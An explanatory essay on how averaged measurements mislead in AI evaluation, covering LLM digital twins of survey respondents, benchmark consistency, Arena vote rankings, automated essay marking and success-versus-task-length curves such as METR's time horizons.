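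Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation from the same real answers, using six models and 17 tasks. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across the questions one person answered were medium to large.

Both calculations are valid. A correlation across questions can show whether a twin has a realistic overall pattern of opinions, but anyone who wants to know which voters will support a policy or which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people. A high correlation across questions can mislead in the same way as a pooled mood model that seems accurate until someone compares it with each person's own average.

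### Differences between groups

A twin that fails to capture individuals might still capture differences between groups, such as young and old or employed and unemployed people. Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues tested this in *Population Fidelity* (2026) with simulated respondents described only by demographic facts. They used four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. They divided real respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and asked models to answer as a member of each group.

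One of their scores, accuracy, compares the simulated distribution of answers with the real one in each group, then averages over groups. Another, structure, measures whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the simulation. It is the rank correlation between the distances separating each pair of groups in the survey and the distances separating the same pairs in the simulation. The score is 1 if the pairs are in the same order in both, and 0 if the two orders are uncorrelated.

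Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.832 and the median structure score was 0.060. (These combinations are unrelated to the mega-study's 164 outcomes.) A baseline that gave every group the survey's overall distribution of answers was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the survey's real overall result, which a pollster hoping to avoid a survey wouldn't have. Still, it shows how little the accuracy score depends on knowing anything about the groups.

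Most models made the groups too similar. A few exaggerated the differences, but usually between the wrong groups. Training models on answers from Germany or Mexico didn't reliably help. Training on Mexican answers brought the model's average answers closer to the real Mexican average, but the model didn't reproduce the differences among Mexicans any better. Part of the low structure score may come from the survey itself, because answers from small groups vary by chance, which would lower even a perfect model's score.

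*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a better result on an easier test, which checked only whether a simulation got the direction of a group difference right, such as which of two groups supports a policy more. A purpose-built simulator was right 84.3% of the time on surveys from the same families as its training data, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics and 50% for guessing. Language models can therefore have useful knowledge of which way groups lean, even if they misjudge how much the groups differ.

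### Can twins make up for missing respondents?

Suppose a researcher planned to survey 1,000 people but recruited only 900. Adding answers from 100 twins as if they were human would also add the twins' errors. A safer method, prediction-powered inference, uses the 900 people's answers to estimate their twins' average error, then subtracts that error from the twins' results. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but makes it more precise only if the twins contain information about individuals.

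If ρ is the correlation between twins and people, the best possible reduction in the estimate's variance, with unlimited twins, is

maximum reduction = ρ²

To make up for a missing 10% of respondents, the correlation ρ must be above about 0.32, so that ρ² is above 0.10. In an experiment, researchers have to calculate ρ within each condition, because otherwise it would partly reflect the treatment effect, which twins can reproduce without any information about the individuals.

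In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 12 experiments, again with twins from the public dataset. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The effect was fairly close in size, at 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins. But the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003, so the twins gave essentially no information about which people would answer differently from the rest of their group.

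The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, which would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, too little for the twins to make up for a 10% shortfall. The average effects were also unreliable, with the right direction in only seven of the 12 experiments. The experiment with the highest individual correlation was not one of the seven.

These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, so Wang and colleagues tried newer ones on a study of how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, where knowing someone's party should help. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222, and no model's variance reduction exceeded 6.9%. Real answers could correct much of the models' average error, but a correction that depends on surveying people doesn't show that the models can replace them.

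Better predictions about individuals do not guarantee a better picture of the population, either, as in the invented poll. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with more and more facts about each person and measured both kinds of accuracy at every step. In 26% of the steps, one improved while the other got worse. On a question about immigration, extra facts made one model right about more individuals but raised the simulated share answering "quite good" from 35% to 44%, when the real share was 31%.

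Simulating more than about 50 to 100 people did little to reduce the error in the population result, because the remaining error was bias. A poll of 10,000 simulated people could therefore have a tiny margin of error and still be wrong.

### The developers' reply

The best defence of twins is that most of these tests gave them too little relevant information or used weak models. In November 2026, Park and colleagues revised their study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and combining each person's interview with their answers to other survey questions. These twins matched 72.8% of people's answers. Twins built from demographics matched 60.4%, and always giving the most common answer matched 59.3%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The twins built from interviews and survey answers therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%, while the demographic twins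 closed about a twentieth.

The revised study also reports a correlation of 0.64 for individual questions with ordered answers, far above the mega-study's 0.20. This is good evidence that twins can capture real differences between people on some subjects.

Part of the improvement probably comes from how closely the information matched the questions. For example, a twin could predict someone's view of sex before marriage using that person's answer about sex between young teenagers. Most questions in the mega-study covered new material. But related survey answers can't fully explain the improvement, because twins built from the interviews alone still matched 69.4% of answers. The researchers had also removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions.

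In the revised data, always giving the most common answer, without any knowledge of the individual, would score 75% (59.3 divided by 79.5) on the ratio used for the well-known 85% figure.

The developers' evidence on average effects is more mixed. In the original version, twins and people took part in the same five experiments, and the correlation between the sizes of their effects was 0.98. One experiment had an effect about ten times larger than any other, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.75. The twins' results correctly indicated which experiments would work, but in three of the other four they exaggerated the effect by a factor of three to nine.

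Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data. The researchers write that the results don't establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones, and that anyone who needs accurate effect sizes, subgroup differences or population distributions must first check that the simulation gets those right.

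### Where twins are useful

Twins are well suited to piloting a survey. A researcher can try out 50 versions of a question overnight, discard those that confuse the model or get the same answer from every twin, and give the best few to real people. If the twins are wrong, the researcher may discard a good question, but the error won't produce a false finding about the public.

With more care, a language model can estimate an average. The simulator of European populations predicted answers to questions it had not been trained on with an average error of about 4.5 percentage points, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 points. But these questions came from surveys like those in its training data. For an unfamiliar subject, researchers need some real answers to check the average.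 Famous experiments are a poor check because their results may be in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

Ranking people is reasonable only when mistakes do little harm and someone has tested the ranking on the relevant topic. A company might use digital twins to choose which customers to invite to an interview, but it shouldn't use them to decide which employees to dismiss.

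Twins should not make decisions for a person or speak on their behalf. Even the best twins gave a different answer from the real person on about 27 questions in 100, and nobody can identify those questions without asking the person. People also change about 20 answers in 100 when they retake the survey, but the new answers are still their own. In the mega-study, twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or stronger political views, so replacing real respondents with twins would misrepresent these people most.

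## Benchmark scores averaged over tasks

A benchmark score is the share of test items a system solved. A buyer who sees only the score doesn't know which items the system failed, or whether it would fail the same ones again. Similarly, someone who knows only that a digital twin matches 73% of a person's answers doesn't know which answers it gets wrong.

### Two ways to score 80%

Suppose two systems each score 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 items. System A has an 80% chance of solving each item, while System B always solves the same 800 and never solves the other 200. An accountant wants to use one of them to add up a supplier's invoices every week. If her task is like an item drawn at random from the benchmark, each system has an 80% chance of getting the first week right.

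After that, the two systems differ. System A will make a mistake in about ten weeks of the year, and its chance of getting four weeks in a row right is only 41%. If the accountant can recognise a wrong total, she can run System A again, and at least one of three tries will be correct 99% of the time. System B will probably make no mistakes all year, but it has a one in five chance of failing every week, in which case running it again won't help.

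If the accountant can test before buying, B is the better choice, because one trial shows whether it can do her task. A programmer whose software checks every answer automatically might prefer A, because it eventually solves every task. If the accountant doesn't know which kind of system she has, ten correct totals in a row would be good evidence that it is reliable on her task, since A would get all ten right only 11% of the time.

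The benchmark's developers can tell the systems apart by running every item twice.

| Result of two runs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 64% | 80% |
| Right once | 32% | 0% |
| Wrong both times | 4% | 20% |

If p is the chance of solving a given item, and the runs are independent, then over all the items

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

The left side is the expected share of items that a system solves both times. The variance of p is 0 for System A and 0.16 for System B, which explains the difference between 64% and 80%. On a large benchmark, two runs per item are enough to estimate this variance, although they give little information about any one item.

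*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this property outcome consistency. A system that fails every item is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't measure quality. Repeating identical items can also miss a weakness, since a system may always solve one version of a problem but fail a slightly different one. The accountant's invoices change every week, so she needs to know about both kinds of failure.

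### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models for both, using 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The Google researchers began with social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial questions, identified 23 narrow skills that the questions required, and wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to fail. The finished exam covers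 20 of the skills and has 136 families of four closely related questions, with each family built from a seed.

Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every question in a family correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. But given up to four tries, they succeeded in every family, so they could answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

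Some of that drop occurs because more answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. Even with only two tries per question, a model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only 78% of families (0.97⁸). The best models did better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. These models resemble a mixture of the two invented systems, reliable on most kinds of question and erratic on a few.

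*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam; 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Questions with an image made up 58% of the exam, so they produced errors at roughly twice the rate of text-only questions. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

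The exam doesn't measure how often everyday questions go wrong, because the researchers selected seeds that a model had already failed on. Some seeds may have been selected because of a single chance error. Comparing success on single tries with consistent success is more informative, since both figures come from the same questions.

Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97%, more than half of attempts at a 23-step task would fail if every step carried the same independent risk. But errors cluster, so the number of steps depends on the kind of work. A process that only handles text might run much longer without a mistake, while one that counts objects in a photograph at every step might fail much sooner.

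### The weights can pick the winner

Someone who uses a system for several kinds of work needs an average score, but not necessarily the benchmark's average. This invented example compares two systems on the same test.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coding items solved | 90% | 70% |
| Translation items solved | 50% | 80% |
| Average if half the items are coding | 70% | 75% |
| Average if three quarters are coding | 80% | 72.5% |

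System Y has the higher average if coding makes up less than 60% of the items, and System X does if coding makes up more. Both rankings are correct, but a software company that relied on the first average would buy the wrong system.

A plain average gives each type of task a weight equal to its share of the items, even if nobody chose that share. Humanity's First Exam has 52 questions about following constraints, such as formatting rules, and eight about cause and effect. Following constraints therefore counts six and a half times as much as cause and effect in the overall score, a ratio that few users' needs will match.

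The two systems are tested on the same items, whereas the two hospitals treated different mixes of patients. A system that does better on every type of task therefore has the better average, whatever weights the benchmark uses. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking only if each system does better on at least one type of task.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), an average score estimates how a system would do on new items from the same source, provided that the test items are a random sample from that source, there are enough of them, and the system's developers didn't train on them. A conclusion about any other set of tasks needs further evidence. The software company therefore has to correct the weights and also show that the benchmark's coding items resemble its own work.

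### Ratings built from votes

Leaderboards based on human votes don't use a fixed list of items. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, and gives each AI model a single rating. A model rated 400 points above another is favored by about ten to one in a direct comparison.

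That rating averages over all voters and all their prompts. The French government's arena, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that its ranking depends on which prompts people submit and who chooses to take part, and describes the positions as indicative. Votes measure whether an answer seems helpful, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that they are a weak check on whether it is true.

The overall rating is of little use to a database programmer, because only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about the database language SQL. A stable ranking for SQL alone would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and collecting those would take around a million votes in total. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to read a prompt and predict a rating for each of 130 models on that prompt. The trained model can pool evidence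 from similar prompts, so it doesn't need thousands of votes on each topic.

The predicted rankings varied widely by topic. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at suspenseful horror stories. The researchers then built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best on it, and entered it on Arena in January 2025. It took first place with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model available to it.

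A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons, so a typical user would have lost little by always using the best overall model. The gap grew to 51 points, or about 57% of comparisons, when the researchers compared each contender's worst category of prompt. They thought the winning router's lead over the other three routers might be luck, but all four beat the best single model.

Later studies make stronger claims, some of which their data can't support. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last in votes on the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. They also found that five rankings together "covered" 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

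The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicts it well. Together, a confident ranking and its exact reverse would cover every decisive vote, even if people voted at random. The study also tested rankings on the votes used to fit them, and some groups had as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. Grouping votes by language separated the models much more sharply than grouping them at random, which is better evidence that language matters.

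Noise is an even bigger problem in rankings for individual users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the global one was 0.43 with Elo ratings (the system used in chess) and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that the global ranking fails most users. But some of these users had cast only 25 votes, and 20 models make 190 possible pairs, so even someone who agreed completely with the majority would get an erratic ranking. The large gap between the two methods on the same votes also suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the calculation rather than from people's tastes. Simulating users who all share the global preferences, with the same number of votes each, would show how much disagreement appears even when tastes are identical.

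More pairwise votes would not reveal whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary populations choosing among models a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, opinions are more mixed, but the votes on every pair of models split exactly as in the first. The Bradley-Terry method therefore ranks a, b and c highest for both populations. Those three include the favourite of everyone in the second population, but they are the three models that 40% of the first like least.

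Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. A list of the top k models is "locally stable" if no model outside it is preferred to the entire list by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three, so the list is not locally stable. Replacing c with f would make it stable. They show with Arena data that the standard ranking can break the rule in practice. Their alternative requires each user to compare several models, because one vote per person can't show which preferences occur together in the same person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines another use of repeat votes, measuring how strong people's preferences are.

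### Marking essays at three universities

A benchmark can mislead a buyer even when the task has the same name everywhere. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The table shows each model's agreement with the human marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements count for more than small ones.

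| University | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| Nottingham | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.345 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.282 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 agreed most with the human markers at Cambridge and least with those at the other two universities. A university in Manchester that chose it because of the Cambridge results would have picked the weakest model by this measure.

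The researchers also tried 27 versions of the prompt on a smaller set of assignments, and each model did best with a different one. Including the full marking criteria increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 but barely changed the other two models' error. The best prompt also seemed to differ between universities, but Corsi and colleagues caution that this may be chance, since they had only 27 complete Cambridge assignments for the comparison.

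The models' average error hid larger errors on the weakest and strongest work. The models gave almost every assignment a mark near 60, so a 10-mark difference between two assignments shrank to about 3 marks. Their marks were off by 3.8 on average for work that human markers had placed between 60 and 64, but they were nearly 12 too high for assignments below 50 and nearly 12 too low for first-class work. Some of this would happen with any imperfect marker, because an unusually high or low human mark is partly luck. But luck in the human marks can't explain why the machine marks were much less spread out than the human ones at every university.

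Running the models again would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, its marks barely changed, so these errors resemble System B's. Asking a second model would not have helped much either, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated.

Changing the weights would not help either. The average error was about 3 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and giving both the same mix of grades would have removed only 0.4 of that. The models were less accurate on Manchester assignments even when the human marks were similar. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. In earlier studies, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, and this study had only one mark for each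 assignment. The tests date from March 2026 and newer models may do better, but a university would still need to test them on its own marked work.

### Publishing results item by item

If developers published the result for every item, users could apply their own weights, look at the items closest to their work and check whether two systems fail in the same places. Ryan Burnell and co-authors made an early case for this in *Science* in 2023, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for requiring it. Some large collections already release item-level results, but often in formats that are hard to combine. The 2026 paper introduces OpenEval, a repository that puts items, model responses and scores into a common format.

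*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes another shared repository, where contributors can submit a file of item-level results with each score but don't have to. It also records how each test was run. In one of its examples, two contributors report different scores for the same model on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, because they used different testing software. The repository keeps both scores with their settings, whereas an average would not show how the model scored under either setup.

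Item-level files are much less useful if they record only one run. Systems A and B would then each produce a file with about 800 passes and 200 failures, and nobody could tell which failures would recur on every run.

The main risk of publishing test questions is that they can end up in training data, and later models may then score well because they have seen the answers. For that reason, Humanity's First Exam published only 112 of its questions and kept 432 private. The public questions cover 28 families across 20 skills, so a user who cares about one skill will often find only one family for it. Even the overall score is imprecise with so few families. If a model passes 86% of the 28, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

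Developers could instead publish a pass or fail for every private item, along with the skill it tests. This would let users reweight the results without seeing the questions, but they would have to trust that the questions were fair and the labels accurate. Arena-style leaderboards are less prone to leakage because users keep writing new prompts. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that people can work out which model wrote an answer and vote to push it up the ranking.

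### When one number is the better guide

A score for a narrow category can be a worse guide to that category than the overall average. Suppose a system solves 80% of all items but only 12 of the 20 that involve invoices, or 60%. Chance alone gives a 20-item score a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the 60% is an unreliable estimate of the system's true success rate on invoices. If true success rates differ between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best weight for the invoice score is 25/(25 + 80), or 24%, with the rest on the overall average, which gives an estimate of 75%. With 500 invoice items and the same 60% score, the weight would rise to 89% and the estimate would fall to 62%. A mood app should combine a population's average with a user's own ratings in the same way.

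The overall average deserves this much weight only if a system that is good at one task tends to be good at others. Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 that language models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, as people do on intelligence tests. Part of their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls almost certainly the largest public database of such results.

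How much of the variance in scores a common factor explains depends on which models are compared. Suppose task-specific strengths have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a group that runs from very weak to very strong models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points and account for 225/(225 + 25), or 90%, of the variance in scores on a task. Among the leading models alone, its standard deviation might be only 3 points, and it would account for 9/(9 + 25), or 26%. A single score is therefore less useful to a buyer who has already narrowed the choice to a few leading models.

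Arena's votes fit this pattern. In May 2026 its top 50 models were within 50 points of each other, so the first would beat the fiftieth only about 57% of the time. Frick and colleagues measured how well different ratings predicted 41,507 votes held back from training. A single rating per model predicted the votes a little better than a coin toss, and prompt-specific ratings improved on the single rating by several times that margin. For these votes, a common factor therefore explained much less than the match between model and prompt did.

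A single score that everyone agrees on in advance also makes selective reporting harder. With 20 categories to choose from, the developer of a mediocre system can probably find one in which it leads. As another safeguard, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that banks and similar firms keep the measures separate and set a minimum for each before testing begins. A system that breaks rules too often then fails, however many tasks it completes. If several systems pass, the bank can reasonably choose between them using an average weighted to match its own work.

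## Success curves that no single task follows

Developers often report a curve instead of a single score, plotting a system's success rate against the number of tries, the length of the task, or the amount of training. Each point is an average over many tasks. If the tasks differ, the curve can have a shape that none of them has, and predictions based on it can be badly wrong for a particular task.

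### Ten tries at easy and hard problems

Suppose a system works on a large set of problems and a program checks every answer. Each try has a 50% chance of success on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half. The average success rate on a single try is 25.5%.

In ten tries, the system solves 99.9% of the easy problems and 9.6% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Even a hundred tries would raise the total only to 82%. If every problem had a 25.5% chance of being solved on each try, ten tries would solve 95% of them, because the system would fail ten times in a row only 5% of the time (0.745¹⁰).

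A forecast based on the average success rate is too optimistic for any such mixture, because extra tries help only with unsolved problems, which are increasingly the hard ones. Among problems still unsolved, the success rate is 25.5% on the first try, 17.4% on the second and 1.1% on the tenth. The system's chance of solving any given problem is the same on every try, so the falling rate doesn't show that its later attempts are worse.

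### Exponential for each problem, a power law on average

A 2024 study by Brown and co-authors, *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models many tries at mathematics and coding problems. The average success rate followed a power law in the number of tries, k:

−log(average success within k tries) ≈ a·k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When success is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of tries cuts that share by the same proportion. If b is 0.35, a doubling cuts it by about 22%, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 720 times as many tries. On a single problem with a 25.5% chance per try, eight more tries are enough to cut the chance of failure to a tenth.

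Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out a puzzling difference between single problems and averages over many problems. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after k tries is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially, meaning that each extra try cuts it by the same proportion. The average over problems falls much more slowly because p varies from problem to problem.

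The simplest case is a set of problems whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share unsolved after k tries is then exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. This is close to a power law with b equal to 1, although each problem follows an exponential.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. What matters is how many problems have a success rate close to zero. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant, then for large k

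−log(average success within k tries) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is just another constant. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b requires a density of that form near zero. Roughly speaking, after k tries the system has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The share still unsolved therefore depends on how many problems have p below about 1/k. A smaller b means a larger share of very hard problems and a slower curve.

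The set with success rates of 50% and 1% doesn't meet this condition, because it has no problems with success rates below 1%. Once the easy problems are solved, the unsolved share falls exponentially, by 1% per try. Problems that the system can never solve would also prevent a power law, since the curve would level off below 100%.

The researchers checked their account on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, using many recorded tries by the Pythia language models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The exponential fall is weak evidence, because it follows almost automatically when tries are independent and the model doesn't change. The distribution of success rates is more informative, and it had the long tail of very hard problems that the theorem requires.

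This suggests a better way to forecast what more tries would achieve. The usual method calculates average success for several values of k and extends the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues instead count the successes on each problem, estimate the distribution of p, and calculate the whole curve from it. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual method's, and it needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computing to match the usual method's accuracy.

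On the real mathematics data, the two methods gave similar exponents when both used every recorded try, but this doesn't show that the new method forecasts better from fewer tries. The new method also requires a guess about success rates too low to observe. A problem with no successes in 1,000 tries might have a success rate of one in 2,000 or one in a billion, and a forecast for a million tries depends on how many problems of each kind there are.

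The average curve can't show why extra tries help so little. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already derived the power law from differences in difficulty between problems. It also fitted the curves by assuming instead that all problems are equally hard and that successive tries increasingly resemble each other. Both versions matched the data well. A developer would improve the system's ability on hard problems if the first explanation were right, and make its tries more varied if the second were. Deciding between them requires results for individual problems.

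### Where to spend the next try

A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard. After one failure, a problem in the mixed set has a 17.4% chance of being solved on the next try, compared with 25.5% for an untried problem. If the aim is to solve as many problems as possible, it is better to try a new problem than to retry the failed one.

If the system sticks with each problem until it solves it, it needs an average of two tries for an easy problem and 100 for a hard one, or 51 overall. If it moves to a fresh problem after every try, it needs about four tries per solution. With 1,000 tries and plenty of problems, it would solve about 20 by sticking with each one and about 255 by moving on after every try.

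Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, work out this effect for power laws. When the exponent is below 1, which is the more common case, the theoretical average number of tries needed to solve a random problem is infinite. Sticking with each problem then brings diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.5, a budget 100 times as large solves only ten times as many problems. The researchers prove that the best policy, among those that use independent tries, is to give every problem one try in rotation and drop those the system solves. This holds for any mix of difficulties and doesn't require knowing in advance which problems are hard.

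The policy also saved tries and money in experiments on programming exercises, school mathematics, academic questions and real software bugs. It requires a reasonably reliable way to check answers, and it does not help someone who needs the answer to one particular problem, since any tries on other problems are wasted.

The mix of problems also affects how a system learns. A common method for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in effect weights each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the system's success rate on that problem. The weight is 0.25 for a problem the system solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, found that such training raises average accuracy by raising middling success rates to high ones. It does less for problems the system almost never solves, so the benefit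 of extra tries shrinks. Focusing training on problems with success rates between 25% and 40% gave the best results within 100 tries.

### Failure rates that fall although no task gets safer

The same effect occurs when a system works on a long task and may fail at any moment. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next interval, given no failure so far. A task with a constant hazard has a half-life, the time in which half of all attempts fail.

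Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at fragile tasks with a half-life of one hour and 100 at sturdy tasks with a half-life of ten hours. In every hour, an attempt still in progress has the same 50% chance of failing if the task is fragile and the same 6.7% chance if it is sturdy.

| Hour | Fragile attempts left at the start | Sturdy attempts left at the start | Failure rate in that hour, all attempts |
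|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 28% |
| Second | 50 | 93 | 22% |
| Third | 25 | 87 | 16% |
| Sixth | 3 | 71 | 8.5% |

The pooled failure rate falls because the fragile attempts fail early, leaving mostly sturdy ones. A fragile task that has lasted five hours still has a 50% chance of failing in the sixth, but a manager who saw only the last column might stop supervising attempts after five hours.

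The demographers James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin described this effect in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985). The frailest people in a population tend to die first, so the death rate among survivors can fall even if nobody's own risk does. One of their examples was released prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. Each person's risk may be falling, or those with a constant high risk may have gone back to prison early. The pooled rate is the same in both cases, but a parole board would want to know which is true before ending someone's supervision.

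### What a 50% time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely quoted curve of success against task length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the system can work alone for two hours. When systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

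METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI system several times on each task and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

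The curve passes through 50% at the horizon h, but that 50% is an average over different tasks of about that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs on the same task would have all succeeded or all failed only 3% of the time.

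Retrying therefore helps much less than one would expect from the 50% average. If the system has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, six tries raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%. If it had an even chance on every task, six tries would raise the rate to 98%.

Differences between tasks of the same length matter even when the target success rate is 80%. Suppose a system has chances of 95%, 80% and 30% on three equally long tasks. It solves the middle task 80% of the time but a randomly chosen one only 68% of the time. An online reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calls these "typical" and "marginal" success. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task but less than one minute for a random one, and argued that METR's published horizons were therefore about ten times too long.

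Commenters who work with METR replied that its curve already reflects much of this variation, because METR fits it to all tasks of each length. The author then withdrew the claim that METR had measured typical success. One commenter, a statistician, had also built a model that allowed for the variation and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The distinction is sound, but the claim of a tenfold overstatement is doubtful.

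### The half-life model and its tests

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results: an AI system has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would take to do the task. This is what we would expect if a long task were a chain of equally risky steps and one mistake ruined the whole. The success rate is then

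P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

A system with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes and its 99% horizon 1.7 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change. It can be written as

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong.

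Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that AI systems overcome problems as they work, and that humans are better at this. But the analysis of METR's data can't establish that, because it uses only each task's length and whether each run succeeded, not when a run went wrong. The falling hazard is inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones, so mixing tasks of different difficulty could also produce it.

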